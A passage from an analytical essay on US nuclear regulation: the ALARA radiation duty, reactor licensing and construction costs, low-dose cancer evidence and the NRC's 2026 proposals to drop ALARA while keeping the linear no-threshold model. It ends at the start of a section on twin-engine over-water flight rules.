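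The general duty in Part 20 has no such figure. In a guide for laboratories and other users of radioactive materials, the NRC recommended $1,000 but acknowledged that a wide range of values could be justified. Power companies often spent more than the official amount, because a worker who has reached the year's dose limit can no longer work in radioactive areas that year. The extra spending made business sense, but it can make an expensive precaution look like normal practice, which an inspector might then expect elsewhere.

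Improvements in technology had a similar effect. A robot or a better shield could make a lower dose achievable, and a licensee that declined to buy it had to defend its judgement about what was reasonable. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026) report in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* that the industry's main complaint was that "reasonable" is subjective. Radiation safety officers, like other cautious officials, also had an incentive to recommend one more precaution.

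The NRC long denied that the rule required any of this. When it rejected petitions against LNT in 2021, it said licensees had to take reasonable measures but did not have to reach the lowest possible dose. By July 2026, when it proposed to drop ALARA, it was arguing that people read the phrase as "as low as possible", according to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026). Both statements can be true, since a licensee could meet the legal standard and still be unsure that an inspector would agree.

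## Nuclear licensing and its costs, 1954 to 2026

Radiation limits and ALARA mostly govern the small doses of radiation from a nuclear plant's normal operation. Licensing law also covers accidents. Its central standard has barely changed since 1954, but regulators have added many requirements under it. Much of the industry thinks these requirements made American reactors too expensive to build, while critics blame the high costs on the companies that built the reactors.

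### Adequate protection and the two-step licence

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors. It requires the regulator to find that a plant will provide "adequate protection" of public health and safety but does not define the phrase. Courts have accepted that adequate protection does not mean zero risk, and the NRC generally presumes that a plant that meets its regulations provides adequate protection. Unlike the Delaney Clause, the standard lets officials change their minds as the evidence changes.

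The Act also set up licensing in two steps. A company first obtained a construction permit based on a preliminary design. When the plant was nearly finished, the company applied for an operating licence, and the regulator reviewed the final design. This suited a young technology because engineers could settle the details as they learned.

In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld this approach in a case about Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit. Labour unions had argued that the government should establish that the reactor was safe before allowing construction. Justice Douglas agreed with them in dissent because he thought officials would struggle to refuse a licence once a company had spent millions. The company also risked spending the money and then finding that the requirements had changed.

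In 1989 the NRC introduced the combined licence, which authorises both construction and operation before building starts. It also began to certify standard designs and approve sites in advance. The agency still checks near the end of construction that the company has built what the licence describes. Companies can still apply for a construction permit first and an operating licence later, and several developers of new reactors have chosen this route because their designs are unfinished.

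### Rules written for large water-cooled reactors

Most NRC requirements for reactor design date from when nearly every plant on order was a large reactor cooled by ordinary water. A company with a different design must often ask for an exemption by showing that a requirement does not fit its reactor and that the reactor is safe without it.

NuScale, an American company, needed more than a dozen exemptions for a small reactor that the NRC certified in 2023. Even though the reactor uses ordinary water, it has no pumps to circulate the coolant. Each 50-megawatt module sits in a shared pool, and a plant could have twelve. These were some of the mismatches:

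| Existing requirement | NuScale's reason for an exemption |
|---|---|
| Reliable electricity from the grid and from on-site sources for safety systems | The reactor can shut down and cool itself without electricity |
| A system to replace water lost through small leaks | The containment vessel keeps enough water in reach of the core |
| Minimum numbers of operators, in a table that stops at three reactors | One control room would run all twelve modules |
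| Control systems that can reliably hold the reactor shut down after an accident, even if a control rod sticks | The reactor might briefly restart at low power, but without damaging its fuel |

The staffing exemption is close to a technicality, because the staffing table was written without a twelve-reactor control room in mind. The last exemption is more serious. Regulators have good reason to want a reactor to stay off, and the NRC accepted NuScale's argument only after analysing how likely a restart was and what its effects would be. An exemption can therefore be a sign either that a rule is out of date or that a new design gives up a safety margin that older plants have.

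NuScale says it spent more than $500 million on its application, though much of that must have paid for engineering it needed anyway. In 2023 its first planned customer, a group of Utah utilities, cancelled its project after the expected price of electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour.

### Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island

In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks around electrical cables and set fire to the foam seal. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. These included cables for both the normal cooling systems and their backups, because the two sets ran too close together.

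The NRC responded in 1980 with a detailed fire rule. A plant had to separate its main and backup cables with a barrier that could withstand fire for three hours, or use one of a few set alternatives, such as 20 feet of clear space plus detectors and sprinklers. Many existing plants had no room for this, and the NRC granted hundreds of exemptions. In 2004 it added a voluntary option that lets a plant use its own fire-risk analysis. Fire was still a real danger, but the original rule had specified the remedy too narrowly.

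The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 had a much larger effect. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control panel light led the operators to believe the valve had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but very little radiation reached the public.

The NRC paused licensing for about a year and issued many new requirements. Plants had to improve training, instruments and control rooms, and add an engineer to each shift. They also needed an emergency plan for everyone within about ten miles. At Shoreham, on Long Island, the county government concluded that evacuation was impossible and refused to take part. The utility closed the $6 billion plant in 1989, before it had operated commercially.

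These requirements applied to dozens of unfinished plants, where a change could mean tearing out new work. Delay was also expensive, since a utility that had borrowed $3 billion at 12% paid about $1 million a day in interest.

The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 exposed weaknesses, and American plants later became much more reliable. They produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. The new requirements probably helped, but so did better management and an inspection body that the industry set up for itself after the accident.

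### The backfit rule

A backfit is a change that the NRC orders at a plant it has already approved. The agency tightened its rule for ordering backfits in 1985, after utilities complained of constant changes. It now had to show that a new requirement would substantially increase safety and that the improvement justified the cost.

Suppose a $10 million modification would halve the chance of a severe accident, from 2 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 100,000, at a plant with 20 years left to run. It would prevent an average of 0.0002 accidents over those years. If an accident would expose the public to 2 million person-rem and cause $20 billion of other damage, the modification would avert an average of 400 person-rem and $4 million of damage. The NRC values each person-rem averted at $5,200, so the total benefit would be about $6 million. That is less than the modification's cost, so the agency could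 not easily justify requiring it.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, challenged the rule in court. In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington, which also rejected the FDA's exception for cosmetic dyes that year, struck the rule down. The judges held that the NRC may consider cost when it requires more than adequate protection, but not when it decides what adequate protection requires. The 1985 wording had blurred this distinction, so the NRC issued a clearer version in 1988, which the same court upheld in 1989.

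Much therefore depends on where the NRC draws the line. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, it treated portable pumps and generators as necessary for adequate protection, so plants had to get them whatever the cost. NRC staff also wanted filters on the emergency vents of some older reactors, but admitted that the benefits they could put in dollars did not cover the cost, and the commissioners declined to require them. Someone who distrusts estimates of very rare accidents could reasonably have required them.

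The backfit rule protects companies from new requirements, but it does not oblige the NRC to re-examine old ones. A requirement that would fail the cost test today can remain in force because the agency adopted it before the test existed.

### What American reactors cost

The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) compares what utilities expected to pay for 75 reactors with what they paid. The figures are inflation-adjusted overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction.

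| Construction began | Reactors | Expected cost per kilowatt | Actual cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $612 | $1,279 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $741 | $2,180 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $829 | $2,889 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $1,220 | $3,882 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $1,263 | $4,817 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $1,630 | $4,377 |

The earliest group of reactors already cost twice as much as expected, and utilities finished most of them before the Browns Ferry fire, so neither accident can explain the overrun. Regulation might explain part of it, because requirements for emergency cooling and environmental review were already growing in the early 1970s. Some of the early estimates were also too optimistic.

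Construction costs rose less steeply in France until about 2000. The national audit office, the Cour des comptes, reported in 2012 that construction cost about €1,070 per kilowatt at Fessenheim, which opened in the late 1970s, and €2,060 at Chooz, which was finished around 2000, both in 2010 euros. A single state utility built most French reactors in long series of nearly identical plants. But France's next reactor, Flamanville 3, had a budget of €3.3 billion and cost about €13 billion before interest, by the utility's own figures.

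In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found that costs in South Korea fell by roughly half between its first reactor in the 1970s and its recent ones, while the country kept building and repeated its designs. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that the Korean figures came from the industry without an independent audit and that overnight costs leave out the cost of delays. Korean prosecutors had uncovered forged safety certificates for reactor parts in 2012 and 2013, so some of the savings may have come from poor quality control.

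France and Korea both had safety regulators, which is evidence that safety rules don't inevitably make reactors unaffordable. It is weaker evidence about American rules, because the countries also differed in wages, ownership and how often they changed designs.

### How much of the increase came from safety rules?

The physicist Bernard Cohen made the best-known case against the regulators in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). He argued that tightening requirements had quadrupled the real cost of a plant. He reported that during the 1970s a plant of a given size came to need 41% more steel, 27% more concrete, 50% more piping and 36% more cable. Those increases alone are far too small to quadruple the cost, so his argument also depends on blaming regulation for most of the extra labour and delay.

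Komanoff (1981), a critic of the industry, reached a similar conclusion from statistics in *Power Plant Cost Escalation*. Among 46 reactors completed between 1971 and 1978, costs per kilowatt rose 142% after inflation. He attributed most of this rise to safety and environmental requirements, which he thought regulators had to tighten as the number of reactors grew. But he used total nuclear capacity to measure regulatory pressure. Because capacity rose every year, his model cannot cleanly separate the effect of regulation from that of other problems that steadily worsened over the same period.

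In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) linked a much lower share of the cost increase, roughly 30%, to safety requirements. They broke down US government cost estimates for 1976 to 1987 into dozens of accounts and looked for the cause of each change. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up about 72% of the increase. In a separate study of the containment building, they found that falling labour productivity was a major cause of rising costs, and that workers at recent plants had achieved as little as a thirteenth of the output the industry expected.

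| Study | Period | Share of cost growth due to safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen | 1970s and 1980s | Nearly all |
| Komanoff | 1971–78 | Most, including environmental rules |
| Eash-Gates and colleagues | 1976–87 | About 30% |

The 30% estimate is probably the best of the three because it uses detailed accounts, but it is uncertain because the researchers had to decide what caused each change, and the causes overlap. If a crew waits two days for an inspector because its manager scheduled the work badly, both regulation and management contributed. The estimate also leaves out the years before 1976, when much of the early growth in requirements took place. A share between a quarter and a half seems defensible for the period since 1976, but nobody has a reliable figure for the whole history.

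### The case against managers and markets

In 1985 *Forbes* magazine called the American nuclear programme "the largest managerial disaster in business history". At Diablo Canyon in California, for example, engineers used the wrong drawings for some earthquake supports because the plant's two reactors were mirror images. The NRC suspended the operating licence in 1981, and the checks and repairs took years. Lovering and colleagues found that most reactors still under construction at the time of Three Mile Island cost between $3,000 and $6,000 per kilowatt, and a few cost far more. These reactors all had the same regulator, so much of the variation must have had other causes.

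Growth in electricity demand also slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, from about 7% a year before it. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, many of them before Three Mile Island.

More recent experience also counts against the view that licences are the main obstacle. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued combined licences for 14 reactors at eight sites. Companies have finished only two, at Vogtle in Georgia. They abandoned two in South Carolina partway through and never started the others, mostly because gas was cheap. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) understates the number of approvals when it repeats a think tank's figure of only two nuclear plants since 1989.

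Vogtle's expansion cost more than $30 billion, against an original estimate of about $14 billion. Construction started before the detailed design was finished, factories delivered faulty modules, and the main contractor went bankrupt. Regulation also contributed. In 2009 the NRC began requiring designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large airliner, and the manufacturer had to redesign the building around the reactor. In December 2025 the agency proposed a conditional sunset clause for that requirement, which would expire on a set date unless the NRC decided it was still needed, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*.

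### Licensing reform since 2024

Congress ordered the NRC in 2019 to write a licensing framework for advanced reactors. The agency published a proposal in October 2024, and one stated aim was to reduce exemption requests (NRC 2024). The final version, Part 53, followed in March 2026, seven years after the order. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, performance-based alternative to the older licensing rules, which remain in force. Under Part 53, a company proposes its own measures of risk and shows that its design meets them using a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood and consequences of different accidents.

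The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut some licensing fees, created prizes for new designs and directed the NRC to consider the benefits of nuclear power. It did not change the adequate-protection standard. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 went further in May 2025, directing the agency to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. POWER Magazine's *NRC Targets Faster Nuclear Licensing With NEPA Streamlining Proposal* reports that at least 21 of the NRC's 67 active rulemakings were connected to the order by July 2026.

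The largest of these is the NRC's 553-page proposal *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, issued on 1 July 2026. It would let companies depart from the general design criteria, the basic requirements for reactor design, without an exemption. They could also propose risk-based or performance-based alternatives to many detailed requirements. An official quoted in Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) called regulating by exemption "inherently inefficient". Companies would still have to show that their designs were safe, so removing the need for an exemption would save less work than it might seem to.

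The proposal would also make it harder for the NRC to order changes to certain approved designs during construction. The evidence on cost supports this part best, since rework and delay added so much to construction costs in the 1970s and 1980s. Other provisions would double the length of a renewed operating licence to 40 years and, once the NRC has accepted an application for review, let builders start on parts of the plant that do not affect safety.

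Another change would allow reactors in more populated areas if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it. That could conflict with the 1987 ruling if the NRC used the benefits to decide how much protection was adequate.

The NRC estimates that the package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion in total, or $802 million with future savings discounted at 7% a year. Even the larger figure is about 6% of what Vogtle cost. Faster construction could be worth much more, but construction speed depends on builders as well as regulators.

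Public comments on the proposal closed on 31 August. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported that a final version was due to reach the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The NRC had not published one by late November, so the old requirements still apply. A second reactor proposal followed in September. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported that it would change how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants, which probably means revising the backfit rule.

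Some smaller changes are already final. In October the NRC allowed applicants to reuse safety evidence from reactors that the Energy and Defense Departments had authorised. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared this would bypass independent civilian review. The NRC replied that it would still judge each design itself. New procedures for disputed licences, with firm decision deadlines, apply to cases announced from 3 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*.

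The agency also wants less advice from its independent committee of reactor safety experts. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* describes a November rule that would limit the committee mainly to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

Flexible rules need experienced people to apply them, because reviewers can't just compare a design with a checklist. The NRC has been losing such people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the departing staff were the most senior and experienced, FedScoop reports, and the White House had proposed cutting nearly 200 more positions. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes new reactors, supports the rewrite, but in *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* it asked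 for safeguards to ensure the new rules still provide adequate protection.

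## Low-dose evidence and the move to drop ALARA, 2005 to 2026

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove ALARA from its rules but keep LNT, the model that ALARA rests on. It objected to what the ALARA rule had led companies and inspectors to do. Nobody has shown since 2005 that small doses are harmless, and large studies of workers have somewhat strengthened the case that doses below 100 mSv cause some cancer, although they cannot measure the effect of the few millisieverts that most people receive.

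### Two national reviews in 2005

In 2005, committees in the United States and France reviewed much the same research and gave different advice. The American committee, working for the National Academies, concluded that the evidence was consistent with a straight-line relationship between dose and cancer risk, with no threshold. It estimated that if 100 people each received 100 mSv, about one would develop cancer from the radiation and 42 would develop it from other causes.

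The French Academy of Sciences and National Academy of Medicine accepted LNT as a practical tool for writing rules for doses above about 10 mSv. They warned against using it to predict cancers at low doses, especially below 10 mSv. Their argument was mainly biological. Cells repair damaged DNA, and badly damaged cells often die before they can become tumours. If these defences work better when few cells are damaged, a straight line drawn from high doses will overstate the risk at low ones.

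The disagreement is about whether the defences are ever perfect. A single track of radiation can break both strands of a DNA molecule, and cells sometimes repair such breaks wrongly. In 2012 NRC staff wrote that a threshold could exist only if repair were completely effective at low doses or if a single track could do no harm, and they thought both unlikely. If the defences work well but not perfectly, the line would be shallower near zero, but no dose would be completely safe. The French evidence therefore supports a lower estimate of risk better than it supports a threshold.

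### Studies of nuclear workers

The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki received their doses in an instant, whereas nuclear workers receive small doses over many years, which is closer to what regulators control. The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) combined the records of 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States. Its 2023 results, in the *BMJ*, covered about 28,000 deaths from solid cancers, meaning cancers other than those of the blood. The death rate from these cancers rose by 52% per gray of cumulative dose, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. (For the gamma rays that most of these workers received, one gray equals one sievert.)

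At 100 milligrays (mGy), that is a relative increase of about 5%. It would raise a worker's risk of dying of cancer from a normal 20% to about 21%. This rise of one percentage point is roughly twice what the usual coefficient of 5% per sievert predicts, though the lower end of the interval is close to that coefficient.

If there were a threshold below 100 mGy, the slope should flatten among workers with low doses. When the INWORKS researchers excluded workers above 100 mGy, the estimated slope instead roughly doubled, to 112% per gray, with an interval of 45% to 180%. Below 20 mGy, the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish a large effect from none.

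Most of the workers' files in the study do not record whether they smoked, so the researchers repeated the analysis without lung cancer, and the result changed only modestly. Early dosimeters were also less accurate than modern ones. These problems make the exact slope uncertain, but they give no particular reason to expect a true slope of zero.

The American Million Person Study follows radiation workers and veterans of nuclear tests. Nuclear News reports that the study and INWORKS are both still running, and that their results so far support a linear association between dose and some types of cancer. Among the roughly 135,000 nuclear power workers in the American study, the evidence was stronger for leukaemia than for solid cancers.

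A September 2025 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* examined lower doses. It compared the radiation doses that 3.7 million children in the United States and Canada received from medical scans with their later blood cancers. The risk rose by about 254% per 100 mGy. But children who had received only 1 to 5 mGy had a 41% higher risk than unexposed children, while the study's linear model predicts an increase of about 8% at 3 mGy. One likely reason for the gap is that doctors scan children who are already ill, and some of those illnesses are early signs of cancer or make it more likely. The researchers excluded scans in the months just before a diagnosis, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The study is good evidence of a risk at tens of milligrays but much weaker evidence of a risk at one or two.

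### Why a bigger study would not settle it

To test LNT at 5 mSv, a little under two years of natural background radiation in the United States, researchers would compare people who had received an extra 5 mSv with an equal number who had not. They would follow both groups until everyone had died.

At the usual 5% per sievert, the expected excess is 0.00025, which takes the risk of fatal cancer from 20% to 20.025%. Chance alone makes the difference between two groups of *n* people vary, with a standard error of

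√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / *n*)

For an 80% chance of detecting the excess at the usual 5% significance level, the excess must be about 2.8 times its standard error. Solving for *n* gives 2.8² × 0.32 / 0.00025², or about 40 million people in each group, compared with 310,000 in all of INWORKS. Halving the dose would quadruple the required number.

Even 80 million people might not be enough, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias. If smoking adds 10 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer, and 30% of one group smokes compared with 30.25% of the other, smoking alone would produce the whole 0.025-point excess, and no study of free-living people can match its groups that closely.

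The NRC cites a 2020 analysis of studies at doses of 10 rem or less, which found that any threshold could be no higher than 1 rem (10 mSv), a fifth of the annual legal limit for workers. If the analysis is right, a threshold might matter for people living near a plant, but it would not make the worker limit a safe dose.

### Failed attempts to change the rules

The NRC kept its 1991 radiation rules despite pressure to tighten or loosen them. In 1990 the ICRP lowered its recommended limit for workers to an average of 2 rem a year over five years, but the NRC kept its limit at 5 rem a year. In 2008 its staff began working to bring the rules closer to newer ICRP advice, and later recommended a lower limit for workers. The commissioners rejected the lower limit in 2012 but let the rest of the work continue. In 2014 the agency asked for comments and received 90 individual replies and about 3,000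 form letters. Most commenters opposed the changes because they doubted that the benefits would justify the cost. The agency ended the work in December 2016 after deciding that the existing rules protected people adequately.

In February 2015, three petitions asked the NRC to stop basing its rules on LNT. According to the NRC, the petitioners wanted to raise the annual worker limit from 5 rem to 10, raise the public limit a hundredfold to the same level, and end the stricter limits for pregnant women and children. They also wanted to abolish ALARA, on the theory, called hormesis, that low doses of radiation benefit people by stimulating the body's defences.

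The agency took six and a half years to answer the three petitions. It denied them all in August 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for hormesis and because no authoritative national or international advisory body supported using it to set rules. It answered complaints about the cost of ALARA by saying that ALARA required only reasonable measures, and in 2026 it still called that description accurate.

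### The executive order and the Energy Department

Executive Order 14300 reopened the question in May 2025 by directing the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA. Zhang quotes the order's claim that the two "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results", such as requiring nuclear plants to protect against radiation below natural levels. The order also told the agency to consider "determinate" limits, under which any dose below the limit would be acceptable, with no need to consider whether it could be lower.

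The comparison with natural radiation does not show that an equal dose from a power plant is harmless. Under LNT, an extra millisievert adds the same risk whatever dose a person already receives. Natural background is still a useful guide to how large a risk is, and people do not usually move house to avoid it.

Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, recommended in July 2025 that the United States drop ALARA and raise the dose limits. The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors and those that contractors run for it, acted first. It removed ALARA from its radiation rules in January 2026 without adopting a direct replacement, partly to reduce "economic and operational burdens", according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Zhang notes that the department did this without public rulemaking.

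The NRC planned to take public comments only on a finished draft. The Conference of Radiation Control Program Directors, whose members run state radiation programmes, sent its views in January 2026. Nieh (2026), the NRC's chairman, replied that under another executive order the agency's rulemakings were now "nonpublic" until publication. Many states license radioactive materials themselves under agreements with the NRC, and they would have to change their own rules to match the NRC's.

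### Keeping the model and dropping the duty

The NRC published the proposal in the Federal Register on 15 July 2026. In it, the agency rejects a definite threshold for cancer because scientists have not agreed on any dose below which radiation causes none. It finds that no alternative to LNT is ready for regulatory use and calls LNT "the most appropriate available consensus model". The agency largely kept the scientific position of its 2021 decision.

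It nevertheless concluded that the duty built on the model had become unworkable because people had come to read it as requiring the lowest possible dose. Licensees could not tell when they had reduced doses enough, and inspectors could enforce the duty selectively. Its main evidence was that companies differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a person-rem and generally spend far more than the official value of $5,200.

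That evidence would be stronger if the NRC could show how much of the spending came from fear of inspectors and how much from the business reasons for keeping workers below the annual limit.

Licensees would replace ALARA with a "graded approach to dose management", in which set doses trigger set precautions. A worker who may receive more than 100 mrem in a year must have training, and one who may receive more than 500 mrem must have individual monitoring. Both requirements already exist. The change would remove the separate duty to keep looking for reasonable ways to reduce doses below the limit.

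Guidance would describe cost-benefit analysis at $5,200 per person-rem as one acceptable way to decide whether to take further precautions. It would let licensees skip any analysis for doses to members of the public below 25 mrem a year. This amounts to a de minimis exception, which courts refused to let the FDA and the EPA make under the Delaney Clause. The Atomic Energy Act has no ban like Delaney's, so the NRC has much more room to make one.

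Suppose a hospital expects 50 visitors each to receive 40 mrem a year, or 2 person-rem altogether. A screen that halved their doses would avert 1 person-rem a year, so under the guidance the hospital could decline to install it if it cost more than $5,200 a year. If each visitor were expected to receive 20 mrem, the hospital would not need to do the calculation.

The NRC says that the new definition restores the original purpose of ALARA, but it goes further in one respect. ALARA calls for lowering doses even below the limit if the cost is reasonable, whereas the new definition aims only for reasonable assurance that nobody exceeds the limit. Under LNT, a worker who received the full 5 rem in a year would still have an added 1 in 400 risk of fatal cancer from that year's dose.

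Someone could therefore accept the NRC's diagnosis and still want a different remedy. The agency could have kept the duty and added a stopping point, such as $5,200 per person-rem. It considered clarifying what ALARA means, but decided that a clarification would not last because the habits formed around the term were too strong. This is a judgement about how inspectors and companies behave, and radiation research cannot confirm or refute it.

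### Effluents and other changes

The main dose limits would stay the same, but the NRC would relax many of the rules around them.

| Subject | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who need to exceed 5 rem in a year | Special procedure with a lifetime cap, which nobody has used | Up to 10 rem in a year, if the five-year total stays within 25 rem |
| Radioactive emissions | 10 mrem a year to the most exposed person | 25 mrem, or a higher figure below 100 mrem if reducing it costs too much |
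| Public limit of 100 mrem a year | Exceptions up to 500 mrem | Exceptions case by case, with no fixed ceiling |
| Public dose in any one hour | 2 mrem | No hourly limit |
| People caring for a hospital patient treated with radioactive material | 500 mrem, or usually 2 rem with an exemption | 2 rem without an exemption |

Kriha and colleagues give the new limit for carers as 5 rem, but the NRC's explanation and Pillsbury both give it as 2 rem. Kriha and colleagues also point out that a company would have to report an unplanned breach of the annual worker limit only if the worker's five-year total exceeded 25 rem.

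The extension for workers would keep the five-year maximum at 25 rem, the same total that 5 rem a year already allows, but let doses vary more from year to year. A worker who had received 1 rem in each of the past four years could receive 10 rem this year and 10 the next, but only 3 the year after.

The emissions change would most directly affect the dose a plant's neighbours may receive. The NRC calculates that 10 mrem a year for 70 years adds a risk of fatal cancer of about 3.5 in 10,000, and 25 mrem adds nearly 9 in 10,000. The agency calls both a small fraction of the normal 20% risk. But the higher one is almost 900 times the one-in-a-million risk that Congress had in mind for pesticide residues in 1996. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the NRC's calculation is for a hypothetical person who gets the largest possible dose every year for life. When the EPA studied 412 facilities,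 most produced doses below 1 mrem a year and none exceeded 10.

If facilities already meet the stricter standard, as those low figures suggest, relaxing it may save them little beyond paperwork. The NRC estimates that the whole radiation proposal would save about $10.5 million a year, of which $9.5 million would go to the industry. That is a small sum for a requirement that the agency blames for "significant economic costs", though it could not quantify every benefit, and any gain from quicker design of new reactors might be larger.

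The higher emissions figure also depends on the EPA. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA can leave radioactive air emissions to the NRC only if it finds that the NRC's rules provide an "ample margin of safety". The EPA made that finding for 10 mrem, and the NRC thinks the EPA could make it for 25.

### Responses

Nieh defends the change in *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* as replacing "an open-ended expectation" with requirements that an engineer can design to. The NRC (2026) said when it announced the proposal that keeping ALARA as a separate expectation could add cost without a measurable safety benefit. That is true almost by definition at very low doses, because nobody can measure the benefit there even if it exists.

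The industry agrees with the NRC and says that doses will stay low anyway. KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* quotes Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, as saying that plants would not "let everything run up to the limits". Work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive, so plants have a reason to keep doses down. That reason is weaker for emissions, which affect people the company does not employ. Existing plants would not have to change anything, and Nieh expects the main effect to be on new designs.

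The Union of Concerned Scientists opposes the change. Its director of nuclear power safety, Edwin Lyman, told the same outlet that parts of the proposal could raise permitted doses, and he singled out emissions. Zhang quotes his colleague Chanese Forté as saying that scientific evidence should decide such rules, not "the suggestive whims of the executive branch". The NRC reached the conclusion the group wanted on LNT, so their remaining dispute is mostly about ALARA and the limits around it.

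The main advisory bodies still recommend the principle under another name. The ICRP and the International Atomic Energy Agency ask regulators to require "optimisation" of protection, which the agency's glossary defines as keeping exposures as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account. The NRC argues that a licensee that follows the new rules will have optimised its doses, so the United States will still meet its treaty obligations. The NCRP, a US advisory body, found no scientific reason in 2018 to change most of the numerical limits. It had already recommended cutting the limit for the lens of the eye from 15 rem a year to 5, because cataracts may form at lower doses than experts once thought. The NRC considers that finding preliminary and would leave the limit unchanged.

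Two health physicists interviewed by Nuclear News supported parts of the proposal. Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University agreed that people had "consistently misinterpreted" ALARA, but he said the NRC had overlooked key studies supporting LNT. He thought the savings were small enough to disappear if workers began to see their jobs as riskier and asked for more pay. He also pointed out that very low emission limits make it easy to answer claims that nuclear plants harm their neighbours, an advantage the industry might regret losing.

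Nicole Martinez of Clemson University, an ICRP member, liked the graded approach but wanted individual monitoring to start at 100 mrem. She did not see how the NRC could allow doses above the annual limit without tracking a worker's lifetime total, since under LNT the total determines the risk. She also worried that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses. Critics had complained that ALARA was subjective, but she suspected that some of the changes were "just a different type of subjectivity". The cost-benefit test supports her suspicion, because its $5,200 figure depends on an assumed risk per rem and a chosen value for a life.

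### No final rule by December 2026

Executive Order 14300 set a deadline of November 2026 for final rules. The public comment period on the radiation proposal closed on 31 August, and ASNT (2026), a society for industrial testing specialists, reports that the NRC refused requests for more time. The agency completed other rules under the order in October and November, according to FedScoop and K&L Gates. But it does not appear to have published a final radiation rule by the start of December, so ALARA still binds its licensees.

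Pillsbury expects lawsuits if the rule becomes final. Kriha and colleagues think keeping LNT makes the proposal easier to defend, because the NRC reached the same conclusion in 2021 and little new evidence has appeared since. Removing ALARA may be harder to defend, since the agency must explain why it now needs to remove a duty it described as reasonable in 2021. It would have to base its explanation on its experience as a regulator, and much of that experience was already available when it denied the petitions.

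## Twin-engine flight over water, 1936 to 2026

A 1953 American rule limited twin-engine airliners to routes within one hour's flying time of an airport. Regulators later replaced this flat limit with an approval system called ETOPS, and in steps they have allowed flights more than five hours from a diversion airport. They could loosen the rule in large part because airlines can count the engines that stop in flight, unlike the cancers caused by a few millisieverts of radiation, which nobody can count.

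### The 60-minute rule

From 1936, an American airline flying twin-engine aircraft had to show that its route had landing fields at least every 100 miles. By 1945 the limit was 45 minutes from an airport. In 1953 regulators adopted the 60-minute rule, which barred aircraft with two or three engines from routes that took them more than an hour from a suitable airport, at their speed with one engine stopped.

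The rule suited the piston engines of the time. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis 2013) reports that in 1952 these engines failed about once every 4,000 hours, and that a double failure occurred about once every eight million flight hours. The second figure follows from the first for a twin that is an hour from an airport. Either engine can fail first, so the chance of a first failure in any hour is 2 in 4,000. The chance that the other engine then fails during the one-hour diversion is 1 in 4,000, so the chance of both is 1 in 8 million. At that rate, a fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 2,500 hours a year, could expect one double failure every 16 years.

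Piston engines became less reliable as they grew more powerful, which gave four modest engines a second advantage over two large ones. Four-engine aircraft could still be unreliable, and people called the Boeing Stratocruiser "the Boeing trimotor" because it lost engines so often.

At first the rule had little effect on airlines, because few twins had the range to cross an ocean. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, recommended a looser limit the same year. It allowed 90 minutes at normal speed with all engines running, a distance that takes a twin about two hours on one engine.

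### Jets and the missing reason

Jet engines have fewer moving parts than piston engines, and they did not become less reliable as they grew larger. In 1958 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the new American aviation regulator, required airlines to overhaul jet engines every 1,000 hours. By 1968 the interval was 8,000 hours.

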